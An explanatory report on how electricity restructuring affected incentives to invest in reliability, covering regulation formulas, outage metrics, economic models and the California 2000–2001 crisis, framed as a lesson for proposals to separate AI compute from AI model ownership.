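# Reliability after electricity restructuring, and what it says about separating AI compute from AI models

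## What was separated in electricity, and how is reliability measured?

Electricity restructuring refers to reforms, most of them begun in the 1990s, that broke up companies that had generated, carried and sold electricity. Where the reforms went furthest, one firm now owns the power plants, another owns the wires and a third bills the customer. The common name "deregulation" is misleading, because public agencies still control what customers pay for the wires, and in most of the United States a federal agency can still withdraw a generator's permission to charge market prices. The reformers mostly promised cheaper power. A separate question is whether dividing the work among several owners weakened anyone's incentive to spend money on reliability.

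That question also matters for AI policy, where some proposals would bar one company from owning both the data centres that supply computing power and the AI models that run on them. One objection to such a rule is that each half would have less reason to invest in reliability and safety. Electricity offers decades of experience with a roughly similar split, which some places made and others did not. Borenstein, Bushnell and Mansur (2023), in *The Economics of Electricity Reliability*, compare the power business to any industry in which "a complex web of vertically-related firms" has to coordinate. They add that electricity is possibly the hardest case, because of the physics of the grid and the cost of storage, so some of the lessons probably won't carry over to AI.

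### From the power plant to the bill

Generation produces electricity in power plants. Transmission carries it over long distances on high-voltage lines. Distribution lowers the voltage and takes the power along local streets to homes and businesses. Retail service means buying power on customers' behalf, setting their tariffs and billing them, and it needs almost no physical equipment. The fifth job, system operation, keeps supply equal to demand from moment to moment across the whole network.

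An integrated utility did all of this inside one territory, as a monopoly. In the US most such companies belonged to private investors, and a state commission set their prices by cost-of-service regulation. Joskow and Schmalensee (2024), in *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S*, give the formula for the revenue a commission allows in a year:

R = O&M + D + (r × RAB) + F

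O&M stands for operating and maintenance costs such as fuel, wages and repairs. RAB, the rate base, is what the company originally paid for its plants and lines, minus depreciation to date. D is the current year's depreciation, r is the permitted rate of return, and F covers other items such as property taxes. The commission sets these numbers in a rate case, a quasi-judicial proceeding in which the company, the commission's staff and outside groups argue over the costs of a chosen "test year". The commission can disallow spending it finds unreasonable. In 2023 Georgia's commission disallowed $3.3 billion of the cost of two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear station. After the ruling, prices stay roughly the same until the next case, which may be years away.

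Suppose a utility has a rate base of $1 billion, a permitted return of 8%, operating costs of $300 million, depreciation of $40 million and other costs of $20 million. Its allowed revenue is $440 million. If it builds a $100 million substation that will last forty years, and the commission accepts the expense, its allowed revenue for the first full year rises by about $10.5 million: $8 million of return and $2.5 million of depreciation. Customers pay for the substation, and shareholders earn a return on it for as long as it stays in the rate base. Money spent on trimming trees, by contrast, is an operating cost, which the company recovers without earning a return.

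Restructuring removed power plants from this arrangement in many states, but not the wires. Joskow and Schmalensee stress that state commissions everywhere in the US still regulate distribution by investor-owned companies, using essentially the same formula whether or not the company owns plants.

### Degrees of separation

A government can separate two businesses to different degrees. The mildest step is to have one company keep separate accounts for each business, so that a regulator can see whether one is subsidising the other. A stronger step is to move the power plants into an affiliate, a company with its own managers but the same parent. The strongest is divestiture, the sale of the plants to an unrelated buyer. Incentives depend on who bears the losses. After a transfer to an affiliate, the same shareholders still gain or lose from both the plants and the wires, whereas divestiture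 shifts the plants' gains and losses to the buyer.

Restructured systems have used more than one of these. According to Schmalensee (2019), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Traditional Arrangements for Electricity Supply*, most of them, and perhaps all, imposed some separation between owning power plants and operating the transmission grid, but some required separate owners while others required only administrative separation with some supervision. American states varied similarly. Many required utilities either to sell their plants or to run them in a separate entity at market prices, so a plant that left the regulated utility sometimes kept the same parent company.

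The US also separated operating transmission lines from owning them. An independent system operator (ISO) or regional transmission organisation (RTO) is a non-profit body that runs the wholesale market and directs the flow of power over lines that other companies own. It owns no plants and has no retail customers. The lines' owners collect a regulated return on them.

### Several reforms under one name

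"Restructuring" covers at least three policies, and a state could adopt one without the others. Divestiture, together with free entry for new producers, moved plants from regulated rates to market prices. Organised wholesale markets used auctions to replace dealings inside one company or between neighbouring utilities. Retail choice let customers buy electricity from someone other than the local utility.

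Independent generation, RTOs and retail competition spread unevenly. *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring* (Borenstein and Bushnell, 2015) reports that independent producers generated 1.6% of US electricity in 1997, 25% in 2002 and just under 35% in 2012. Joskow and Schmalensee put the more recent figure at about 45% of the energy delivered to customers, compared with 36% from the plants of investor-owned utilities. In 2021, about 69% of US electricity went to customers in regions with an RTO, and 44% went to customers in markets with significant retail competition. Thirteen states and the District of Columbia have opened retail supply to competition for all customers.

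The gap between the 69% and the 44% can mislead anyone comparing "restructured" with "traditional" states. Three of the largest wholesale markets, PJM, the Midcontinent ISO and the Southwest Power Pool, each include several states that, as Borenstein and Bushnell point out, never seriously considered restructuring their plants or their retail service. Integrated utilities in those states own power plants, recover the cost through regulated rates, and trade in the wholesale market every day. A study that sorts states by market membership will classify these states as restructured, while one that sorts by plant ownership will classify them as traditional.

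Retail choice is the part of restructuring that customers notice, but it has the least to do with reliability. A household that switches retailer gets its power through the same wires. When supply runs short, the operator cuts off whole neighbourhoods, regardless of which retailer failed to buy enough.

The American reforms began slowly. Federal laws of 1978 and 1992 opened the way for companies other than utilities to sell power at wholesale, yet in 1996 these independent producers still accounted for less than 2% of generation. The states then moved quickly until the California crisis of 2000–2001 stopped them. Few of the structural changes were reversed, and Borenstein and Bushnell describe the years after 2002 as a halt rather than a rollback. But of the 23 states that had allowed retail choice at some point, ten had repealed or suspended it by late 2018. RTOs kept expanding into states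 that did not want the other reforms.

In England and Wales, the state owned the industry until restructuring began in 1989, with generation and transmission in one national body and distribution in twelve area boards. The new wholesale market opened with two dominant generating companies and prices well above costs, and later structural changes made it more competitive. In 2013 the UK government committed to a capacity market, which pays plant owners for being available, on top of what they earn from selling power. Britain is hard to compare with the US because its distribution companies had never owned the national power plants. The government also privatized the industry in the same years, so an improvement or a decline after 1989 might come from private ownership, from competition or from the separation itself.

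### Measuring reliability

Utilities summarise outages with a few averages. *Distribution system versus bulk power system* (Eto, LaCommare and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definitions, which count only interruptions longer than five minutes. SAIDI, the System Average Interruption Duration Index, is the number of minutes the average customer is without power in a year. SAIFI, the System Average Interruption Frequency Index, is the number of interruptions the average customer has in a year. SAIDI divided by SAIFI gives CAIDI, the average time taken to restore power.

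A hypothetical town of 1,000 customers has two outages in a year. In the first, a falling branch cuts off 100 customers for four hours, or 100 × 240 = 24,000 customer-minutes. In the second, a substation fault cuts off 600 customers for half an hour, or 600 × 30 = 18,000 customer-minutes.

SAIDI = (24,000 + 18,000) ÷ 1,000 = 42 minutes

SAIFI = (100 + 600) ÷ 1,000 = 0.7 interruptions

CAIDI = 42 ÷ 0.7 = 60 minutes

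At least 300 people in the town never lost power, and nobody's outage lasted exactly one hour, the average restoration time. The averages can also move in opposite directions. If better equipment had prevented the substation fault, SAIDI would have fallen to 24 minutes and SAIFI to 0.1, but the average restoration time would have risen from one hour to four because only the slow repair would remain. So a longer average restoration time is not, by itself, evidence of a worse utility.

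Storms are a bigger difficulty. Most US utilities report their figures twice, with and without "major events". The usual engineering standard defines a major event day as one on which the minutes lost exceed a threshold calculated from the previous five years of daily records. Utilities that do not follow the standard decide for themselves what counts. Including or excluding major events changes the figures a great deal. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes both versions, and its *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State* gives the following figures for the average US customer.

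| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| SAIDI, all events (minutes) | 342.0 | 611.3 |
| SAIDI, without major events (minutes) | 118.4 | 126.0 |
| SAIFI, all events | 1.333 | 1.521 |
| CAIDI, all events (minutes) | 256.6 | 401.9 |

Hurricanes caused most of the difference between the two years. EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) attributes about 80% of the hours without power in 2024 to major events such as Beryl, Helene and Milton. In South Carolina, where Helene cut power to at least 1.2 million customers, SAIDI rose from 167 minutes in 2023 to 3,137 in 2024. Excluding major events, it improved slightly, from 126 minutes to 118.

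Whether reliability figures should include storms depends on their purpose. A single hurricane can outweigh the effects of anything a company did well or badly, but leaving storms out hides part of the benefit of good maintenance, because neglected poles and trees cause outages mostly in the worst weather.

### Kinds of outage

Most power interruptions start with a small, local fault. A tree, an animal or a car brings down a line, the customers beyond it lose power, and a crew repairs it. These are called distribution faults, and they can happen even when power plants have plenty of spare capacity.

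In a generation shortage, by contrast, too few plants are running to meet demand, so the operator sheds load, deliberately cutting off some customers to protect the rest. Operators can usually foresee the shortage. Even in Texas in February 2021, when they cut more than a quarter of projected consumption, the grid kept delivering the remainder.

Load shedding is meant to prevent cascading failure. When supply and demand diverge, voltage and frequency leave their safe ranges. Protective devices disconnect generators from the grid before the deviation damages them, but each disconnection worsens the imbalance and may cause another generator to disconnect. A local fault can spread across a region this way, as one in Ohio did in August 2003, when more than 50 million people lost power.

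Extreme weather can affect all of these. A hurricane can break thousands of distribution lines, and a deep freeze can disable power plants just as it raises demand. Resilience to such events depends on how much equipment survives and how fast crews can restore the rest, and the usual planning standard for generation covers little of this. RMI, a US energy research group, notes that most American regions plan for a supply shortfall on no more than one day in ten years. A region can meet that target even if its power poles are vulnerable to high winds.

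Power plant owners could be responsible for at most a small share of the time customers spend without power. Between 2015 and 2020 the average US customer had 1.34 outages and 5.67 hours without power a year, and Borenstein and colleagues attribute 87% of that time to the distribution system. That leaves about 44 minutes a year for transmission faults and generation shortages together. Other estimates of this remainder are lower. Eto and colleagues, using data that 90 utilities volunteered for 2008 to 2014, put distribution's share of SAIDI at 94% or more. NREL's *Explained*, a 2024 fact sheet from a US government energy laboratory, gives about 15 minutes a year for failures of bulk supply, but it takes its percentage from Eto's group and so adds little independent support.

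Power plants account for only a minority of even the 44 minutes. Reliability rules require the high-voltage system to keep running after losing one or two major components, so when a distribution company records a "loss of supply", the usual cause, according to Eto and colleagues, is the failure of a transmission line that was the only feed for a group of customers. Generation shortages rarely contribute. If restructuring had doubled these shortages, the average customer's yearly outage time for 2015–2020 would have risen by at most 13%, and probably by far less. However, that period ends just before the Texas disaster, and an average over quiet years is a poor guide to the harm done in a rare, very bad one.

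Schmalensee concludes that outage statistics are poorly suited to measuring the effect of restructuring. Outages on the bulk system, where restructuring changed the most, are too rare for statistical analysis. Distribution outages are common enough to analyze, but they depend mainly on decisions such as trimming trees and burying lines, which are made by companies that restructuring generally left alone. The claim about distribution is less certain. A utility that has sold its power plants still has its wires and its regulator, but it is a smaller company with a different mix of assets, and it may not keep spending the same amount on trimming trees.

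## Why might separation weaken or strengthen the incentive to invest in reliability?

Outage statistics are a poor test of restructuring, so this section starts with what economists would expect before turning to particular cases. Much of the argument depends on who pays for a protective measure and who suffers if nobody takes it.

### A flood wall with three beneficiaries

Suppose a power plant stands beside a river, next to the switchyard that connects it to the grid. A flood wall would protect both, averting expected losses of $3 million to the plant's owner, $4 million to the owner of the wires and $12 million to customers. The wall is therefore worth building at any cost below $19 million. Assume that no regulator intervenes and the companies do not bargain with each other. An integrated utility stands to lose $7 million without the wall, so it would build the wall only if it cost less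 than that. A separate plant owner stands to lose only $3 million, so it would build the wall only if it cost less than $3 million.

| Cost of the wall | Separate plant owner | Integrated utility | Worth building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | builds | builds | yes |
| $6 million | does not build | builds | yes |
| $10 million | does not build | does not build | yes |
| $25 million | does not build | does not build | no |

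Separation changes the outcome only if the wall costs between $3 million and $7 million. Between $7 million and $19 million, the wall would be worth its cost but would not be built, even if one company owned both the plant and the wires. The customers' $12 million loss is three times the $4 million that divestiture removes from the plant owner's calculation. These numbers are invented, but customers probably bear most of the loss in a real shortage. A supplier that fails to deliver loses a sale, while Joskow and Tirole (2007), in *Reliability and competitive electricity markets*, note that a price reflecting what customers lose may reach 500 times the average price of energy.

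A regulator can close part of the gap without changing ownership. If a penalty for failing to deliver shifts $5 million of the customers' expected loss to the plant owner, the owner stands to lose $8 million and builds the wall at a cost of $6 million. The owner would also build it for $7.5 million, which an integrated utility facing no penalties would not do, but would still not build it for $10 million.

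The wires owner could also help pay for the wall. If the wall costs $6 million, any payment between $3 million and $4 million leaves both companies better off. Such a deal is harder to reach when the wall protects several companies' equipment, because each can wait for the others to pay. It is also harder when the wires owner can't check that the plant's owner is maintaining the wall.

### Plants and wires under different owners

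*Infrastructure Quality in Deregulated Industries*, by Buehler, Schmutzler and Benz, analyses a similar problem from the network owner's side. In the model, one firm chooses the quality of a network, and another uses the network to sell a final product such as electricity. The seller pays the network owner a set access charge for each unit. The charge does not rise with quality, because regulators find overall quality hard to verify. Better quality attracts customers, and an integrated company collects the full retail price on the additional sales, whereas a separate network owner collects only the access charge.

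Suppose demand is 10 − p + q, where p is the retail price and q is quality, and the access charge is 4. Raising q from 0 to 2 increases an integrated monopolist's revenue from 25 to 36, a gain of 11. Under separation, the network owner gains 4 from the same improvement and the seller gains 7. If the improvement costs 6, the network owner won't make it, even though the two firms together would gain from it.

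Separation can also strengthen the incentive to invest. It usually raises the retail price, because the seller adds its own margin to the access charge. If demand is more sensitive to quality at that higher price, the network owner may gain more from an improvement than an integrated company would. Buehler and colleagues construct examples of this but call them "somewhat contrived". A better contract is a more dependable way to preserve the incentive. If the network owner can charge a fixed fee as well as a price per unit, and can set the fee high enough to take all of the seller's profit, it captures the whole benefit of better quality and invests as much as an integrated company would.

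This model gives a reason to expect underinvestment after a split, but it cannot show how large the effect would be in electricity, where two of its assumptions don't hold. In the model, investment pays off by attracting customers, but households do not use much more electricity when outages become rarer. The model also assumes that nobody regulates the retail price, whereas a commission sets what a wires company can collect.

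Separate ownership also complicates the choice between building plants and transmission lines. A growing city can get extra power from a plant nearby or from a new line to a distant one. As Borenstein and colleagues describe, an integrated utility and its regulator decide on both kinds of investment, and on the retirement of old equipment, in a single process. After a split, the price of using the lines has to guide the decision. In *Keeping the Power On*, Zycher argued in 2000 that too low a price would encourage plants too far from their customers, and too high a price would keep out cheap power from elsewhere. Zycher doubted that system operators would get the price right, because they are non-profit bodies with no property at stake. Zycher also expected each state to hold back on transmission in the hope that its neighbours would pay, though this problem arises wherever a grid crosses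 state borders, whoever owns the plants.

### Free-riding in a shortage

Competition does not have to produce too little reliability. Joskow and Tirole work out conditions under which competing generators and retailers would reach the best outcome possible when many customers do not respond to hourly prices:

- The wholesale price has to reflect the true cost of scarcity.
- Any cuts to customers have to make full use of the plants still available.
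- Retailers have to pay the real-time price for what their customers use.
- Retailers have to be able to choose when the operator cuts off those of their customers who do not respond to prices, and the operator must not cut off those who do.
- Customers have to have the same pattern of demand, though some may use more than others.

Joskow and Tirole themselves call these assumptions very strong, and real electricity markets violate most of them.

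The fourth condition fails because an operator short of power usually cuts off whole neighbourhoods. Suppose ten retailers of equal size have customers on the same streets, and one signs a contract that gets a new plant built. The risk of a shortage falls for everyone, so nine-tenths of the benefit goes to its rivals' customers. The retailer that signed has higher costs than its rivals but no better service to advertise.

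In *Long-Term Resource Adequacy in Wholesale Electricity Markets with Significant Intermittent Renewables*, Wolak (2021) calls this a reliability externality because no retailer bears the full cost of buying too little power in advance. A limit on wholesale prices makes the problem worse. If the price can never exceed $250 per megawatt-hour, a retailer has little reason to pay more than that for a contract signed years ahead. The option of bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to buy in advance. Borenstein and colleagues describe retailers that promise customers a fixed price without securing their own supply, then profit if wholesale prices stay low and close down if they rise.

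This mechanism comes from retail competition and crude rationing, not from divestiture. Integration does not remove it entirely, because neighbouring integrated utilities on the same grid can rely on each other's spare plants, which the industry calls "leaning". Better meters may also weaken it. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that smart meters can already show, after a shortage, which retailers had bought too little, but cutting off only those retailers' customers would require knowing this almost immediately.

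A network collapse creates a wider externality because the plant or line that starts it harms other producers as well as customers. In an orderly shortage, each plant that can still run is extremely valuable, but when the whole network goes down, even working plants stand idle. Joskow and Tirole conclude that operating reserves, the plants held ready to replace sudden losses, are a public good. Everyone on the network benefits from them, so no one has enough reason to pay for them voluntarily. Operators need to buy reserves or require retailers to buy them.

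Wolak's broader complaint is that restructuring made it unclear who is responsible for a shortage. When a single utility served a territory, politicians and regulators knew whom to penalise. After restructuring, the plant owners, the retailers and the system operator can each blame somebody else. This is plausible, but knowing whom to penalise helps little if the regulator rarely does it. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* (2024) argues that American utilities face hardly any penalty for outages even in the wires business, where a single regulated company is clearly responsible.

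### Missing revenue under a price cap

Some plants run only when demand is exceptionally high, and have to recover a year's costs in a few hours. Consider one that runs for 20 hours a year, costs $80,000 a year per megawatt to own, and burns $100 of fuel for each megawatt-hour it produces. It breaks even at an average price of

100 + 80,000 ÷ 20 = $4,100 per megawatt-hour

Suppose a regulator caps the price at $1,000, the upper end of the caps that Joskow and Tirole reported for American markets in 2007. The plant then earns 20 × (1,000 − 100) = $18,000 a year towards its fixed costs. That is $62,000 too little, so an investor who expects the cap to remain will not build the plant.

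Regulators have a good reason to cap prices. Few customers cut their use when the wholesale price rises, so a large generator can push prices very high by holding back supply. Joskow and Tirole also consider a less defensible motive. Once investors have built a plant, a regulator can lower the cap and still rely on the plant to run, as long as the price covers its fuel. Investors who foresee this will want a contract before they build.

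A separate annual payment of $62,000 per megawatt would restore the missing revenue in this example. Joskow and Tirole find that such payments can work if every plant able to run at the peak receives them and all customers share the cost. But if there is market power at many levels of demand, one cap and one payment cannot correct every price. Wolak attributes the missing revenue to retailers' failure to buy power in advance, and doubts that a higher cap would fix it. Texas had a cap of $9,000 in February 2021 and still ran out of power. On Wolak's view, regulators should focus on what retailers have to buy.

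### What a merchant generator loses when it fails

Merchant generators have a financial incentive to keep their plants working that cost-of-service regulation does not give utilities. The formula for a regulated utility's allowed revenue does not include the hours a plant runs. Unless a commission intervenes, shareholders earn the same return whether the plant breaks down in a heat wave or runs throughout. In an energy-only market, a merchant generator earns nothing from a plant that is not running. If its 500-megawatt plant fails for ten hours, it loses $150,000 when the price is $30 per megawatt-hour above its fuel cost, and $5 million when the price is $1,000 above. The incentive is strongest during shortages, when customers most need the plant.

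A price cap weakens this incentive too. In the earlier example, an additional megawatt-hour at the peak is worth $4,100, but a plant that fails to produce it loses a sale at only $1,000. Joskow and Tirole therefore want the penalty for failure to include the lost scarcity value as well as the capped price. Mays and Macey (2023) point out in *Accreditation, Performance, and Credit Risk in Electricity Capacity Markets* that actual penalties are lower than theory would recommend. The argument from lost sales also assumes that an owner has only one plant. If an owner has several, the failure of one may raise the price that the others receive.

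Zycher makes a more optimistic argument based on reputation. Customers would pay extra for reliable power, and a producer that skimped on maintenance would lose that premium once a blackout exposed it. This argument may apply to a large factory with its own supply contract. It is weak for households, because electricity from all the plants mixes on the grid, and customers who lose power cannot tell whose plant failed. Even if they knew, they would need to distinguish neglect from bad luck, which Zycher acknowledges is difficult.

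Separation could also help through specialisation, because a company that runs many plants of one type may learn from each and do the same protective work more cheaply. If a specialist could build the flood wall for $2.5 million instead of $6 million, its own benefit would be enough to justify building it, and the split would have improved reliability. Whether buyers of power plants have this advantage is an empirical question.

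### Overbuilding by integrated utilities

Regulation can lead an integrated utility to spend too much, even though it has looked like the more careful investor so far. In 1962 Averch and Johnson showed that a company that earns a regulated return on its capital may use more capital than it needs. Suppose the commission permits a return of 8% and investors would be satisfied with 6%. Each additional $100 million of plant then brings shareholders $2 million a year more than they require. In the flood-wall example, a utility might build at $10 million because customers would repay the cost with a return, and it might build at $25 million if the commission didn't notice that the wall was worth only $19 million.

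The strength of this bias in practice is uncertain. Borenstein and colleagues, citing Joskow, note that it depends on how regulators apply the rules. The wait between rate cases weakens the bias, and a permitted return below what investors require would discourage utilities from building at all. Still, most of the pressure for restructuring in the United States came from states where excessive or inefficient investment in plants had led to high rates. If integrated utilities built too much, some fall in investment after a split would be an improvement, even if it left slightly less spare capacity.

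It is hard to say how much reliability would be too much. Borenstein and colleagues cite Cramton and Stoft's calculation that the one-in-ten-years planning standard implies a value of $267 per kilowatt-hour for power, or more than $1,000 an hour to keep a home's central air conditioning running. Few people would pay that, but a shortage might also turn into a wider collapse, which complicates the comparison. Markets with separate plant owners have adopted similar standards, so divestiture alone does not end the overspending.

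Return on capital also affects which protective measures a company chooses. Knowledge Problem points out that a wires company profits from replacing wooden poles with metal ones but not from trimming trees, so it may prefer new poles even where trimming would prevent more outages for the same money. Selling the power plants did not remove this bias, because the wires stayed under the same regulation.

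### Quality when a regulator fixes the price

The usual alternative to cost-of-service regulation is a cap on the company's own charges (not on wholesale power prices), typically fixed for four or five years. The company keeps what it saves until the next review, which encourages it to cut waste. But the Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Incentive regulation* (2013) warns that service quality and infrastructure may suffer.

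Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, explains that prices carry little information about how much quality is worth to customers who would buy the product anyway. Suppose 1,000 households would each pay $10 a year for fewer outages, and the necessary work costs $4,000 a year. The improvement is worth $10,000 a year to the households. But if the company cannot raise its price and the households have no other supplier, its only gain is revenue from the small amount of additional electricity it delivers, so it has no commercial reason to do the work. Beil, Kaserman and Ford (1995), in *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation*, state Spence's general result that a price-regulated monopoly supplies less quality than would be best for society. The argument applies whether or not the company also owns power plants.

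Spence suggested that regulating the rate of return might have advantages where quality can vary. *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988) specifies that such regulation raises quality if high-quality production needs more capital, and lowers it if low-quality production does. The capital bias that leads a utility to overbuild could therefore offset some of its reluctance to spend on quality. This bias might encourage a utility to bury power lines, which requires a lot of capital, but would do little to encourage tree trimming.

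Price regulation has had mixed effects on service quality in the telephone industry. Ai, Martinez and Sappington (2004), in *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality*, studied American telephone companies from 1991 to 2002. Under price caps and profit-sharing plans, companies installed new lines faster and customers reported fewer faults, but the companies missed more installation appointments and took longer to fix reported problems. An electricity company with the same pattern would have fewer interruptions but slower repairs, so its total outage time could rise or fall. Britain both privatized its electricity wires companies and put them under price caps when it restructured the industry, so either could be a cause of any later change in their reliability.

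## How did separated firms profit from shortage in California in 2000–2001?

In California's wholesale electricity market, a company that owned several plants could gain when one of them stopped. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) calculate in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* that spending on wholesale electricity rose from $2.04 billion between June and October 1999 to $8.98 billion in the same months of 2000. By spring 2001, the state's largest utility was bankrupt and the system operator had imposed rolling blackouts on several days.

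### Buying at the market price, selling at a frozen one

California's new wholesale market opened in April 1998. The state's three big investor-owned utilities had to sell their gas-fired plants, about 18,000 megawatts, and five out-of-state companies bought most of this capacity. The utilities kept their nuclear and hydroelectric plants and nearly all their customers, and in 2000 they still supplied about 90% of retail demand.

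*A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market* (Joskow and Kahn, 2002) explains that utilities had to use two short-term markets to buy power for customers who had not chosen another retailer. The Power Exchange ran a day-ahead auction, and the system operator ran a real-time market. Other buyers could sign private contracts with generators, but the utilities had almost no such option until late 2000.

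In 1996 the state had fixed the retail price of generation at roughly $60 per megawatt-hour. Officials expected wholesale power to cost about $30, and the utilities were to use the difference to pay off nuclear plants and old contracts that had cost more than they would fetch in a competitive market. In August 2000 the wholesale price averaged $175, so a utility lost about $115 on every megawatt-hour it bought and resold. Most customers still paid the same price as before and had no reason to use less.

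### The shortage

Average day-ahead prices, in dollars per megawatt-hour, were as follows.

| | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| June | 25.8 | 132.4 |
| July | 31.5 | 115.3 |
| August | 34.7 | 175.2 |
| September | 35.2 | 119.6 |
| December | 30.2 | 385.6 |

Part of the increase came from higher costs. The price of natural gas rose from about $2.50 per thousand cubic feet in 1999 to about $6 in late summer 2000. Plants around Los Angeles also needed a permit for each pound of nitrogen oxides they emitted, and the price of a permit rose from a dollar or two to about $35. At that price, permits added $35 to the cost of each megawatt-hour from a plant that emitted one pound per megawatt-hour, and more than $200 for the dirtiest turbines.

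The other big change was a fall in imports. California had long bought hydroelectric power from the Northwest, where a dry year left less water behind the dams. Average net imports in August fell from 6,539 megawatts in 1999 to 3,162 in 2000. Total demand in late summer was only 6% higher than the year before, but Borenstein and his co-authors show that California's own fossil-fuel plants had to produce 76% more. No new plants had opened to help supply it, and most of the state's gas-fired plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s.

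Reliability suffered before any general blackout. Some customers paid lower rates in return for cutting their use on request, and the utilities made 20 such requests between January and October 2000, compared with one in 1999. The operator ordered rotating blackouts on 17 and 18 January, 19 and 20 March, and 7 and 8 May 2001, months when Californians use much less power than in August. By then, according to Joskow and Kahn, gas prices had risen roughly tenfold, imports from the Northwest had dried up, many plants were out of service, and some suppliers may have been unwilling to sell to utilities that might not pay.

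In January 2001 the state's Department of Water Resources took over most of the electricity buying, and the Power Exchange closed. Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in April, and Southern California Edison nearly did too. The department signed long-term contracts worth more than $40 billion at a very bad time to negotiate. Lave, Apt and Blumsack, in *Rethinking Electricity Deregulation*, put the cost of the episode at more than $50 billion.

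### Why idle a working plant?

Suppose a merchant generator owns ten 100-megawatt plants that each cost $50 per megawatt-hour to run. With all ten running, the market price is $60 and the company earns 1,000 × (60 − 50) = $10,000 an hour. One hot afternoon, it shuts two of them. The grid operator has to call on more expensive plants elsewhere, and the price rises to $100. The company now earns 800 × (100 − 50) = $40,000 an hour.

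Now suppose the company has also promised to deliver 900 megawatts at a fixed price of $60. If it shuts the same two plants, it produces only 800 and has to buy the missing 100 at $100. Its profit falls to $4,000. For any commitment of C megawatts,

change in hourly profit = 40 × (800 − C) − 2,000

The first term is the gain from the $40 price rise, which the company earns only on output it has not already promised. The second is the profit it gives up on the two idle plants.

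| Promised at $60 (megawatts) | Profit with all plants running | Profit with two idle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $40,000 | +$30,000 |
| 700 | $10,000 | $12,000 | +$2,000 |
| 900 | $10,000 | $4,000 | −$6,000 |
| 1,200 | $10,000 | −$8,000 | −$18,000 |

The firm in the last row resembles a traditional utility that has to buy some power for its customers, so it wants low wholesale prices. It would have the same incentive if it had promised the power to another firm at a fixed price instead of to its own households. A fixed-price contract can therefore replace common ownership here.

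Withholding power is profitable only when the remaining plants are much more expensive. Using their estimate of California's costs in June 2000, Joskow and Kahn find that removing 1,500 megawatts would raise a competitive price by about $36 when demand was high. When demand was lower, the price would rise by only $3 and the owner would lose money. One large owner can profit this way even if no competitor withholds power or colludes with it.

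### Estimates of market power

To measure how much market power raised prices, Borenstein's team estimated what electricity would have cost if every generator had sold whenever the price covered its running costs. They ranked the fossil-fuel plants by cost, simulated random breakdowns 100 times for each hour, and compared the cost of the last plant needed with the actual price. They attribute 21% of the increase in spending between the two summers to higher production costs. Another 20% was extra income that cheaper plants would have earned even under perfect competition, because the most expensive plant in use sets the price for all. They attribute the remaining 59% to market power.

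Their method counts every departure from competitive pricing, including mistakes and confusion, as market power. But if it had missed some cost of running a plant, the gap between actual and competitive prices should have appeared all year, and it was close to zero from December to April in both winters. They also conclude that generators did not behave very differently in 2000 than in 1998 and 1999. The drop in imports made withholding profitable in many more hours, and higher costs made the same percentage markup worth more dollars.

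Joskow and Kahn reach a similar result from public data. They estimate that even if permits had cost $35 a pound all summer, the competitive price would have averaged $75 in June and $105 in August. The actual averages were $120 and $166. Their estimate for May is higher than the actual price, which gives some idea of the margin of error. Southern California Edison, which was losing money buying power at these prices, commissioned the research.

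They then looked for electricity that plants could have produced profitably but didn't. In June there were 96 hours when almost any gas-fired plant could have made money by running and power could flow freely from south to north. In those hours, the big merchant plants in southern California could have produced 11,308 megawatts but averaged 7,394. The operator's need for reserves could account for at most 1,326 megawatts of the difference, which leaves nearly 2,600 unexplained. In northern California, reserves could account for the whole gap.

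Duke Energy was as separate from the utilities as the other firms, but it had apparently sold about 90% of its potential output in advance, so it had little to gain from a high spot price. Its plants across the state produced 97% of what they could in those hours, while the southern plants of AES, Dynegy and Reliant produced 63%. Duke is only one company, though, and its plants may have been in better condition.

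A comparison of whole markets supports the same explanation. Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia (2008), in *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition*, simulated prices in California, New England and PJM, the large mid-Atlantic market. In the two eastern markets, many generators also had to supply retail customers at prices set in advance. Without those commitments, simulated prices were vastly higher than actual prices, and inefficient use of plants would have added costs equal to more than 45% of production costs with the commitments in place.

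### Enron's trading schemes

Enron, a Houston energy trader, made money from California's rules without needing a large fleet of plants in the state. In 2003 the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale electricity markets, described its methods in *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets*. Enron's traders had given them names:

- In "Fat Boy", Enron told the operator that its customers would use more power than they really would, then collected the real-time price for the surplus.
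- In "Ricochet", it bought power in California, sent it out of the state on paper and sold it back as an import, which could escape the price cap.
- In "Death Star", it collected payments for relieving crowded transmission lines by scheduling power in a loop, so that no line carried any less.
- In "Get Shorty", it sold reserves that it did not have and bought them back later at a lower price.

The commission's staff concluded that many such trades broke the market's rules against gaming, and that manipulation on this scale depended on a shortage and a badly designed market. Common ownership of plants and wires would not have stopped Enron from filing false schedules, but it might have left less trade in the short-term markets for Enron to exploit.

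### How much was simply scarcity?

Some economists think these studies blame the generators for too much. In *On the Exercise of Market Power Through Strategic Withholding*, Hogan and Harvey (2001) challenged Joskow and Kahn's early estimates, and the argument continued through *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power in California* that December. Much of it was about how much a plant could really produce, how much capacity the operator needed in reserve, and which of the two markets' prices a plant was responding to. In *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power* (2001), Joskow and Kahn called some of the points useful but the overall case unpersuasive. By 2002 they had accepted several corrections, such as cutting the allowance for reserves in their price estimate from 10% of demand to 3% and using real-time prices to measure withholding. They still reached the same conclusion, and they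 complained that their critics had offered no estimate of their own.

The hardest question to settle is how much of the unused capacity was due to breakdowns. Counting only units that were already producing power in the hour reduces the unused capacity in southern California to 1,770 megawatts in June, about 440 more than the maximum allowance for reserves, and to 1,118 in August, which reserves could explain entirely. So most of the case that firms withheld power depends on units that were completely shut down, and hourly output data cannot show whether their owners could have run them. Old plants do break down when they are run unusually hard, but June comes just after the spring maintenance season, and the unexplained gap that month amounts to an outage rate of 24%, compared with a historical average of about 7.5%.

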